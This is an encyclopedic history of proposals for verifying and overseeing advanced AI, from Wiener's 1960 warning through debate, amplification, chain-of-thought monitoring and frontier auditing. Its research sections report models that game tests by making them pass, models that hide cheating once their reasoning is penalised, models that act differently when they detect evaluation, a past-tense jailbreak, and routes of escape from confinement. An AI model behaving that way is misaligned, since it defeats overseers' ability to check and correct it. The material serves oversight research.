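# The history of proposals for verifying and overseeing advanced AI systems

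## What it means to verify or oversee an AI system

Verifying and overseeing an AI system means finding out what it can do and whether its makers keep their promises about it, and being able to step in when something goes wrong. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a learning machine might act too fast for its operators to correct it. Researchers, company heads and governments have since proposed mathematical proofs, sealed computers, tests for dangerous abilities, outside inspectors, licences and treaties. Most recent proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

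### Verification and its neighbours

Verifying an AI system can mean showing that it meets a stated specification, in the strict case by mathematical proof. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls the strict case formal verification. The paper itself uses "verification" more loosely, to mean offering arguments and evidence that bear on how likely a claim is to be true.

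Verifying an agreement means gathering evidence that a company or a state is keeping a commitment. This sense comes from arms control. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, quotes an expert panel that describes verification as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is "complying with its obligations". Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, apply the idea to AI and require verification to increase confidence in compliance, a standard well short of proof.

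Verifying an AI system's behavior and verifying that a company or state keeps its commitments are separate tasks, and success at one does not ensure success at the other. A company can have a valid proof about its software and still break its promise to use that software. A state can respect a treaty limit on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) even if every model it trains misbehaves.

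Validation deals with a different failure, in which the system meets its specification but the specification is wrong. Software engineers already treated validation as separate from verification by the time of Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, kept the distinction in 2015 when it divided research into verification, validity, security and control, a scheme set out in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). International agreements have the same weakness. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that inspectors might establish that a country trained a model with fewer operations than a set limit and still not know whether the limit addressed the danger that led to it.

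An evaluation measures some property of a model or of the organisation that runs it, such as how often the model finds flaws in software. It can be useful even if nobody has promised anything about that property. In an audit, an independent party assesses a developer's claims, systems or practices against a standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts formal reviews that an organisation conducts on itself, though outsiders have less reason to rely on those. Oversight means watching a system or its developer with the power to correct or stop it. An auditor who can only publish findings lacks that power, and so does not provide oversight even if they verify a great deal.

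### How companies train and release a frontier model

Where an AI model can be checked depends on how companies develop it. Bengio and colleagues divide development into six stages, which overlap in practice.

To build an AI system, developers first collect a very large number of examples, many of them from the internet, then clean and filter them. Checking this data can matter a good deal. In recent experiments, removing material on biological threats kept models from acquiring that knowledge.

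In pre-training, the next stage, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run one simple procedure for weeks or months. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word slightly more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This stage is attractive to outside verifiers because that many chips are hard to hide and their operations can be counted.

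In post-training, developers refine the resulting "base model", partly by rewarding outputs they want and penalising outputs they don't. They typically alternate between adjusting the model and testing it until they are satisfied with the results. If they use the same test repeatedly during training, they end up tuning the model to pass it, so an outsider checking the model learns more from a test that the developer has not used.

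Developers then build the model into a system by adding a chat window, filters, web access or software that lets it carry out long tasks. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on models such as GPT-5. A check on the model alone can miss what it does once it can browse the web and log in to accounts.

Release comes next, although companies often use a system internally first or never release it. A rule that requires tests "before release" does not address harm from internal use. If the developer lets anyone download a model's weights, release is also the last chance to withhold the model after a failed check, because nobody can recall the copies.

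After release, developers watch how people use the system and keep changing it, so the version that passed testing in March may no longer be the one on sale in June.

### Why nobody can read a model like a program

A programmer can restrict a program's internet access by writing a rule that refuses any connection to a destination not on a permitted list. Another programmer can find that rule in the code and work out what it does for every possible destination. Proofs about software rely on this correspondence between the written rule and the program's behaviour.

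A learned model consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁ to xₙ by weights, adds the results and a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the total. It then passes on the result, f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Training sets the weights and the constant. Someone who holds the weights can inspect all of them and follow the arithmetic, but does not know what the numbers mean. A leading model has billions or trillions of weights, and a tendency such as "stay inside the permitted area", if the model has it, is spread across a great many of them rather than written in a single line of code.

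Interpretability techniques trace which parts of a model produce which behaviour, but according to Bengio and colleagues, they need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them carelessly. The training objective is no better guide to how a model will behave, since predicting the next word overlaps only partly with being helpful or safe. Developers therefore learn much of what a model does by testing it, which can miss some behaviour. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which researchers got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

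### Five questions to ask of any proposal

The answers to five questions are enough to describe almost any scheme for checking AI: what does the check cover, who carries it out, what access do they have, when do they do it, and what happens if the system fails it?

A developer's own staff have the best access to its AI systems, but also the strongest reason to find no problems. Outsiders have less of that incentive, but those limited to the public product cannot see training records or internal systems. One way round this is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Access can also make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace technical monitoring methods that are not yet feasible.

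Brundage and colleagues warned in 2026 that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding so that it lapses when the assumptions fail. A national regulator may be able to act on a finding by forbidding a product, but a treaty has no such authority above it. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues notes that in arms control, a state that catches another cheating has to respond itself, perhaps with sanctions or by building the weapon too.

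### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a developer announces that an AI system will not act outside its test environment. The test environment is a computer set up for confinement, meaning that the system can affect the outside world only through channels its operators have chosen.

The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues recommends borrowing a method that safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power use for claims like this. The engineers break the claim into smaller ones and give an argument and supporting evidence for each. They label any part they assert without justification as an assumption. This claim breaks into at least four parts, and each calls for a different kind of check.

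| | Proof | Test | Audit | Live monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What does it cover?** | The code that blocks forbidden connections | What the model does when a way out is available | Whether the company uses the confinement it describes | The actions of one run |
| **Who carries it out?** | Specialists in formal verification | The developer or an outside laboratory | An independent auditor | Software, with staff on call |
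| **With what access?** | Source code and a written specification | The model and its tools | Settings, records and interviews | Live activity and a means of halting it |
| **At what moment?** | Before first use and after each change to the code | Before release and for each new version | At intervals and after serious incidents | Throughout the run |
| **What follows a failure?** | Engineers repair the code | The developer retrains or restricts the model | The board or a regulator receives the finding | Staff or software stop the run |

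The proof concerns ordinary code, so it can cover every possible input, including ones that no tester would think of. It rests on assumptions, for example that the chips work as their makers describe. It does not cover the model, which is an advantage here because if the containment holds, it doesn't matter what the model tries.

Developers can test whether the model tries to escape, but they need many runs to rule out a low escape rate. If the model escapes with probability p on each run, and runs are independent, the chance of seeing n runs without an escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, an escape rate above about 1%. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would still produce 300 clean runs about 22% of the time, and would then escape about 500 times in its next 100,000 runs. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at the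 same confidence level takes about three million clean runs.

Testing an AI system assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish between the two. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would produce a spotless record, and repeating the same test would not reveal the problem.

Neither the proof nor the test shows that the company runs the model inside the software that the engineers proved correct. For example, someone may have opened a temporary exception for downloads and forgotten to close it. An auditor with the settings and change records can find this exception and ask staff about who has the authority to approve exceptions, but someone may open another one the month after the audit.

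The monitor watches the system as it runs, so it can catch an attempt by an untested version of the model, through an exception that no auditor has seen. But it raises an alarm only after the attempt has begun, and it responds only to the signs its designers anticipated. If it merely writes a log for someone to read later, it provides evidence but does not amount to oversight.

All four checks could succeed and the claim could still be worthless if the specification put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the list of permitted destinations includes a public software library because the model needs to download tools. The model uploads a program to the library, and strangers install it. The proof is still valid because every connection went to a permitted destination, but the system has acted on computers all over the world. This is a failure of validation, and a person can notice it only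 by asking what the boundary was for.

The evidence about the model is the weakest of the four parts, which is a major reason so many proposals focus on its computer, developer and chips rather than the model itself.

### Anticipation and influence

Early proposals can closely resemble current practice, but showing that they led to it requires evidence beyond the resemblance.

An early proposal anticipates a later practice if it gives the same answers to at least three of the five questions. "Someone should inspect AI companies" matches on only one answer, so it does not qualify. A proposal for independent inspectors to examine each model before release, with access to training records, would qualify even if it proposed a different penalty for failure.

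A claim of influence needs evidence of how an idea travelled, such as a citation, shared authors, or commissioned research that an institution requests and then has available when it makes decisions. Seven people, including Miles Brundage and Yoshua Bengio, co-wrote both the 2020 report that called for a task force on third-party auditing and the 2026 paper that sets out how such audits might work. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*.

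None of these traces is conclusive. People sometimes cite works that did not influence them, and both auditing papers include a notice that a listed author need not endorse everything in them. A missing trace is also weak evidence, since ideas can spread through conversations that leave no record. Two proposals may resemble each other because both drew on an older field, such as financial auditing or arms control, which anyone thinking about AI could have used in 1960 or in 2020. Resemblance alone, even on all five questions, therefore does not show whether one proposal influenced the other.

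### Timeline, 1960–2026

- **1960:** Norbert Wiener warns in *Science* that learning machines may outpace their operators.
- **1973:** The computer scientist Butler Lampson describes the "confinement problem" for computer programs.
- **2000:** Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argues in *Wired* for giving up some dangerous lines of research.
- **January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute circulates its research priorities for robust and beneficial AI.
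- **Early 2015:** Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, calls for government regulation of "superhuman machine intelligence".
- **April 2020:** Brundage and colleagues publish *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*.
- **September 2023:** The AI developer Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **November 2023:** Governments meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit.
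- **August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- **January 2026:** Brundage and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Auditing*.

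## Supervising machines faster than their supervisors

In December 1959, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lectured in Chicago on what could go wrong with machines that learn. *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener complained that the public believed a machine could produce only what people put into it, and therefore concluded that people could always step in and change what it was doing. He argued that this attitude should be rejected entirely.

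### Wiener's argument

His case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A learning machine can do things its designers did not foresee, and do them faster than anyone can work out what it is doing.

2. To correct a machine, people need to know what it is doing while there is still time to act. Being able to switch it off is not enough.

3. Some of what machines do is irrevocable.

Conclusion: people had better be sure, before they start the machine, that the purpose they have given it is the one they really want.

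Wiener's working example for the first premise was IBM's checkers programs. Such a program scored each possible move by weighting factors such as piece count and mobility. It periodically stopped playing to review the record of games won and lost and adjust the weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people might in principle eventually understand any machine, but this could take until years or generations after the machine had finished its task. This could happen even if the machine were only faster than people and not more intelligent.

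He illustrated the second premise with ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the limbs send back no information about their position, so the patient falls over. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in this example happens at electronic speed, and the owner could have shut the factory down on any day of those six months, but he didn't know that he needed to.

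The third premise matters most in war. Wiener thought learning machines would probably control missile launches one day. The machines would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train them would probably leave no survivors. If the game's scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that scored as a victory but destroyed the country.

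The three premises are plausible, but the conclusion follows only when all of them hold. A checkers program meets the first, but a badly played game does no harm. Operators can also make a premise false, for instance by holding each action until a person approves it, but this gives up the speed that made the machine worth having. Wiener mentioned another remedy, that human understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance, but did not say how to achieve this.

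Relying on the purpose is also difficult because people can be mistaken about what they want. The factory owner presumably thought he wanted maximum productivity, so a sincere check at the start would not have saved him. With today's learned models, even the right training objective does not guarantee that the model will pursue the intended purpose.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960 with an article he called a refutation. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, barring the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel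 wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

This argument works against part of what Wiener wrote, because nothing about a checkers program suggests that machines will take control. Wiener had compared machines to clever slaves who end up running their masters' affairs, and had recalled the novelist Samuel Butler's fear that machines would come to dominate mankind.

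But Wiener's main argument applies even to machines without a will. The broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice nearly drowns the boy by carrying water exactly as ordered. Samuel also concedes a good deal by allowing for subsidiary intentions. A factory program told to maximize output might derive the goal of buying all the glass in the region, and this might surprise even the programmer who supplied the original goal and the rules of derivation.

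The claim that a machine puts out only what people put in depends on what counts as putting in. Samuel did not choose the weights in his program, but he did choose the features of the board it could consider, and the quality of his list soon limited how well it could learn to play. He could therefore fairly say of a 1960 machine that the important ideas came from people. That defence is much weaker for a modern model, which learns both its features and its weights from the data.

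Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 paper by Wiener, who still held at that time that the dangers of the machine were those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel preferred this earlier position. He thought Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. In a working draft, Samuel (1981) went further and accused Wiener's followers of doing science a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings.

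He had a point about the record up to 1981, when computers had mostly filed, sorted and calculated, to great benefit. That record can be used to test a prediction that automation in general would go badly. But it provides little evidence about Wiener's stronger claim, which concerned machines that combine speed, learning and irrevocable action, because few computers of the period learned anything and people could undo most of what they did.

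### Good's docile machine and Fredkin's talkative ones

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, reached Wiener's conclusion by a different route, about six months before the Chicago lecture. He expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one, and thought it might end in utopia or in extermination. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

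In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good discussed the cliché that Samuel had relied on. He thought it was becoming less convincing now that programs had found proofs their programmers might have missed. One program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its mirror image. Good proposed saying that a machine had made a "judgement" when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision, and he expected machines that learned by reinforcement to make such judgements.

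This did not alarm him much. He was content to let the machines work out their own way of communicating, and he wanted there eventually to be only one of these "oracles", controlled by the United Nations, to prevent conflict between rival machines. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit and decide to merge. He did not say how the United Nations would tell whether its oracle was giving honest advice.

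*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Good finished in 1964 and published in 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. In his best-known sentence on the subject, Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but admitted that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. The paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early, so it was hardly a call for restraint.

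Good's proviso looks circular because people would be asking the machine how to control it, and they could rely on the answer only if the machine was already under control. This is less of a problem if people can check an answer that they could not have found themselves. For example, anyone can confirm that 8,633 is 89 times 97, though finding those factors takes some work. If people can check advice on controlling machines in the same way, Good's plan could succeed even with a machine that nobody trusts, but not if a bad plan can look as convincing as a good one. Later research on supervision depends heavily on how often tasks can be checked like this.

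Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, was gloomier when Pamela McCorduck interviewed him for her history of artificial intelligence, *Machines Who Think* (1979). He imagined two intelligent machines, Sam and George, standing close together so they could communicate as fast as possible. When a visitor asks Sam what they are talking about, Sam can only answer "Things in general", because before the visitor has finished the question, Sam has said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said to one another.

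The quantity is hyperbole, but a far smaller one would still be too much to read. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words. A program that writes 100 words a second produces that many in 20 minutes. So even if Sam and George spoke plain English and kept a full transcript, their supervisor would fall further behind every day.

Fredkin also doubted that people could rely on switching a machine off, since one that clever could make sure nobody wanted to, perhaps by providing the cure for some disease. He thought that only an artificial intelligence could detect someone secretly building another. This is the earliest of these suggestions to have machines help the supervisors, although Fredkin wanted them to look for hidden projects and did not describe how one machine might check another's work.

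### Scalable oversight

None of these men described a procedure that a laboratory could try. That changed in June 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of its five problems was scalable oversight, the supervision of AI work that people cannot fully check themselves.

Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Its owner wants a result that would please them if they spent a few hours inspecting it, but nobody can do that after every practice run. With two-hour inspections, 100,000 practice runs would take one inspector about a hundred working years. The robot therefore has to learn from quicker signals, such as whether the owner sees any dirt on arriving in the morning, but it may then learn to cover the dirt up. It should also throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone,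 without asking about every object on the floor.

Amodei and colleagues suggested giving the robot its true score on only a small fraction of runs while still requiring it to do well on all of them. It could, for example, learn to predict the result of the slow inspection from signals that are quick to collect. Inspecting one run in a hundred would reduce the hundred years to one.

Scalable oversight restates Wiener's mismatch of time scales as a training problem with a limited budget. It is unclear whether the idea came from Wiener. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, quotes Wiener's warning about purpose in *Human Compatible* (2019), so the warning did reach the field, but the book appeared three years after the term "scalable oversight". The link between *Concrete Problems* (2016) and the next step is far better documented, since Amodei and Paul Christiano helped write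 both that paper and the two 2018 papers that proposed using machines to help supervise machines.

A careful owner could judge the office floor given enough time, but the 2018 papers deal with work that no one could judge directly, however long they had.

**Debate.** Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out this method in *AI Safety via Debate*. It runs as follows:

1. Two copies of a model receive the same question, and each gives an answer.

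2. They take turns making short statements, each trying to show that its own answer is better.

3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.

4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser, over a great many debates.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two models debating where a user should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes two weeks. The debaters have narrowed their disagreement to whether the passport will arrive in time, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about Alaska with everything about Bali.

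Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, and supported this with a mathematical analogy. A judge who can do only a manageable (polynomial) amount of calculation can settle questions in the class NP after hearing a single argument, because a right answer in NP comes with a proof short enough to check. The same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which mathematicians believe is a much larger class, by watching two perfect debaters. Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge has to follow only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments.

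Real debaters are not perfect, and the 2018 experiment was small. A simple program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were picked at random from the written strokes, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole image chose them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a different scheme, called amplification, in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to several copies of the current model, and combines their answers into an answer to the original question. Developers then train the model to give that combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with the improved model.

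If each question splits in two, the model can in principle handle problems of 2ⁿ pieces after n rounds, or 1,024 pieces after ten, without anyone having to judge more than one small step at a time. Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a simple program in place of the person. The model learned to solve them without seeing correct answers to the full problems.

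The obvious worry is that errors accumulate. Combining 1,024 pieces takes 1,023 steps. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only about 36% of the time. It is also unclear how many real problems split this neatly. An accountant can divide up a company's books, but someone with a hunch that the finance director is lying may not be able to say which sub-questions led to it.

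Debate has a similar weakness. After experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a flaw that neither side could find. If one step in a hundred is false, an honest debater who knows only that the conclusion is wrong has a one in a hundred chance of guessing which step it is. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a fix in 2025 in which the opponent assigns a probability to each step and does not need to locate the false one. They prove that debaters do better by being honest in this game, assuming that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

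### Weaker judges, stronger models

By the mid-2020s language models were good enough to act as both debaters and judges. Akbir Khan and colleagues published the most encouraging result in 2024. Two strong models debated questions about a long story that the judge could not read, and they could show the judge verified quotations from it. Weaker models judging these debates chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% for those without help. Human judges chose it 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

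These judges did not know the story, which is different from being less capable than the debaters, and they could rely on the verified quotations. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks the same year. Debate again helped judges who lacked access to a text. On mathematics, logic and similar questions, where judge and debaters saw the same material, the results were mixed when debate was compared with letting the weak judge answer alone. Those tasks are closer to the situation Wiener and Good had in mind.

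Joshua Engels and colleagues asked in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) how fast supervision fails as the gap in ability grows. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side supervises and the other tries to get past it, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. They then estimated how often supervision would succeed across a total gap of 400 points if each model in a chain oversaw a somewhat stronger one.

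| Game | Estimated success of the supervisors |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor planted in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Under the Elo formula, a player 400 points weaker can expect to win 1/(1 + 10^(400/400)) of games, or about 9%. In three of the four games, the chain did little better than that. Debate did much better, but supervision that fails nearly half the time is not enough to trust a system with irrevocable actions. The estimated success rates also fell as the supervised models became stronger. These estimates come from games and a fitted curve, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the trend.

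### Reading the model's reasoning

Since late 2024, AI companies have sold models that write out their reasoning before they answer, often at great length and mostly in ordinary language. This gave supervisors a transcript that people can read, which Fredkin thought they would never have. There is far too much of it for people to read, so developers have other models read it and flag anything suspicious.

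Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps a weaker model supervise it in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). The stronger model sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the stronger model's actions and 95% when it could also read the reasoning, which often stated the plan outright.

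The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers should keep the monitor useful by not training against the reasoning, even if this means tolerating some behaviour they could otherwise have trained away.

Even without such pressure, the written reasoning can leave things out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the right answer into test questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. These low rates are weaker evidence against monitoring written reasoning than they appear, because a model hardly needs to reason to copy a hint. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued the same year that models find it much harder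 to hide their intentions when a task is too difficult to do without writing the steps down, and the most dangerous tasks are probably difficult ones.

In July 2025 some forty researchers from several companies and institutes, including Baker, called this kind of monitoring a "fragile" opportunity and asked developers to track whether it still worked. OpenAI did so in December 2025, when its researchers published 13 tests of monitorability, which is roughly how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing. They found that reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind these models, had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale then in use.

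In September 2026 OpenAI said that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. If the reasoning stops being informative, a monitor can rely only on the model's actions. In Baker's experiment, a monitor that saw only actions missed 40% of the cheating, compared with 5% for one that could also read the reasoning.

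## What technology leaders asked for between 2000 and 2017

Laboratories apply scalable oversight and monitoring to their own AI systems, and a laboratory in a hurry can skip them. Between 2000 and 2017, three technology leaders asked for constraints on the laboratories as well. Bill Joy wanted scientists to abandon whole lines of research and someone to verify that they had. Elon Musk wanted regulators but said little about what they would do. Sam Altman proposed a list of rules, but said in the same post that he didn't expect some of them to work very well.

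### Giving up dangerous research

Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, the computer maker he had helped to found. His essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in the April issue of *Wired*, was about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule) and robotics. He thought robotics might produce an intelligent robot by 2030.

Joy considered these technologies more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they can copy themselves, so a single mistake can spread, whereas a bomb goes off once. They also depend on knowledge more than on rare materials or large factories, which puts them within reach of small groups. Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, wanted to build a sort of immune system to defend the planet, but Joy replied that it might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. Joy also considered emigration into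 space, but thought it would leave most people behind. The only realistic course he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

His precedent was the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries, because the weapons were hard to create but easy to copy. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

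Joy accepted that somebody would have to check whether people kept a promise of this kind. He asked for:

- a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering activity online as well as physical sites

- new protection for intellectual property, so that companies could open their doors without losing their trade secrets

- a code of conduct for scientists and engineers, resembling the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to blow the whistle even at high personal cost

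Joy had also proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. He thought Pugwash had started about 15 years too late.

Joy openly acknowledged that verification would reduce privacy, and he saw that relinquishment would not last without it. But he chose a poor model, because he proposed to scale up a verification regime for biological weapons that did not exist. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. Diplomats were still negotiating one when Joy wrote, and the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union had run a large secret weapons programme for years after signing the convention.

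Joy also gave a strong argument against his own plan. He wrote that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder verification becomes. Telling them apart was comparatively easy in 1945, because instruments can detect radioactivity and nobody can easily hide an atomic test. Joy conceded that his three technologies do not divide neatly into civilian and military uses, and that companies would pursue them for profit. He never said which research on intelligent machines he would stop, so an inspector would not have known what to look for.

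### Two replies to Joy

Joy's worries had begun in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book about humans merging with robots. Kurzweil replied to the essay that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real and said he often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible, but he objected to how much Joy wanted to give up. He argued that cancer patients were waiting for treatments that would come from the same research as new pathogens, and that companies and countries that stopped would fall behind. He also argued that broad bans would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it.

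Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build anything that could replicate itself in a natural environment. Another was a design in which a device could copy itself only after getting the instructions from a secure central server. He also endorsed oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement, so although he was considered an optimist, his view on the need for oversight was close to Joy's.

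A narrower ban restricts less research but is harder to check. An inspector could crudely enforce a ban on all nanotechnology by closing any laboratory that worked on it, but would have to understand the design of each device to enforce a ban only on those that carry their own copying instructions. Both of Kurzweil's examples came from nanotechnology, and he offered nothing comparable for intelligent machines.

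Kurzweil used computer viruses as a test case, and thought the damage they did was less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers and networks. This compares averages, whereas Joy was worried about a single irreversible accident. Kurzweil anticipated this objection, and argued that people tolerate computer viruses because they rarely kill anyone and would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator.

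John Seely Brown, a former director of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and his co-author Paul Duguid thought Joy had tunnel vision. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) lists forecasts that failed because the forecaster looked only at the technology. In 1974, nuclear experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but only about 100 were operating by then. Thomas Malthus had calculated that population would double every 25 years while food grew by a fixed amount each time, so that after 200 years there would be 256 times as many people and only nine times as much food. Population grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace.

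Brown and Duguid's most relevant example was genetically modified food. In the late 1990s the industry seemed unstoppable. Within a few years, protesters, regulators and shoppers had stopped much of it, and one company that had earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn faced costs of hundreds of millions. They concluded that the restraints Joy couldn't find came from society, and that the country needed new institutions as inventive as those of the early 1900s or the early nuclear age. They also warned that exaggerating threats does harm, as when Malthus's arithmetic helped justify harsh treatment of the poor.

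They were especially doubtful about robots, which they thought could barely converse or learn. Experts at a conference in 2000 had collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. That skepticism was a reasonable guide to the next 15 years or so, but it is a much worse guide now that machines converse fluently and learn a great deal from data.

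Brown and Duguid's argument about institutions does not depend on that forecast, but it does not fully answer Joy's fear. People turned against modified crops after the crops were in fields and shops, when farmers could still dig them up. Joy feared technologies whose first serious failure might leave no time for a backlash. For those technologies, the institutions would have to exist in advance. Brown and Duguid did not describe any such institution, and Joy had not described his inspectors either.

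### What researchers had proposed by 2013

By then, a small group of academics and independent writers had spent a decade working on more specific ideas. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* surveyed these ideas, first as a technical report (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013) and then, in December 2014, as a journal article (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. The journal version cites more than 300 works.

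Several proposals included the power to stop research. Yampolskiy wanted boards to review AI projects as universities already review medical studies, with measures ranging from supervision to a complete ban. Richard Posner, an American judge, had suggested a federal board that could forbid any scientific project posing an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson's plan, possibly the most detailed, was for a new treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research. If so, states would have to regulate it or even prohibit it temporarily. He also proposed ethical oversight of researchers and a mechanism for reviewing scientific publications.

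Carl Shulman suggested that machines could inspect a country's secrets without exposing them, if the machines could report only information about treaty violations. Anthony Berglas wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, but later decided this could not work. The writer Gwern Branwen observed that progress in chips depended on a few very expensive factories, which nobody could build in secret. The survey also covers confining an AI to a sealed environment and proving that it will keep its goals when it modifies itself.

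Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation, mainly because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, but they admitted that the best approach was unclear. They rejected broad relinquishment because they knew of no general-purpose technology that people had given up for good. Their first choice was research on safe AI, which the law professor John McGinnis wanted governments to fund instead of regulating at all. Even Kurzweil had become less confident about AGI. He doubted that anyone could yet devise a strategy to guarantee its safety, and hoped that a society with good values would produce machines that shared them.

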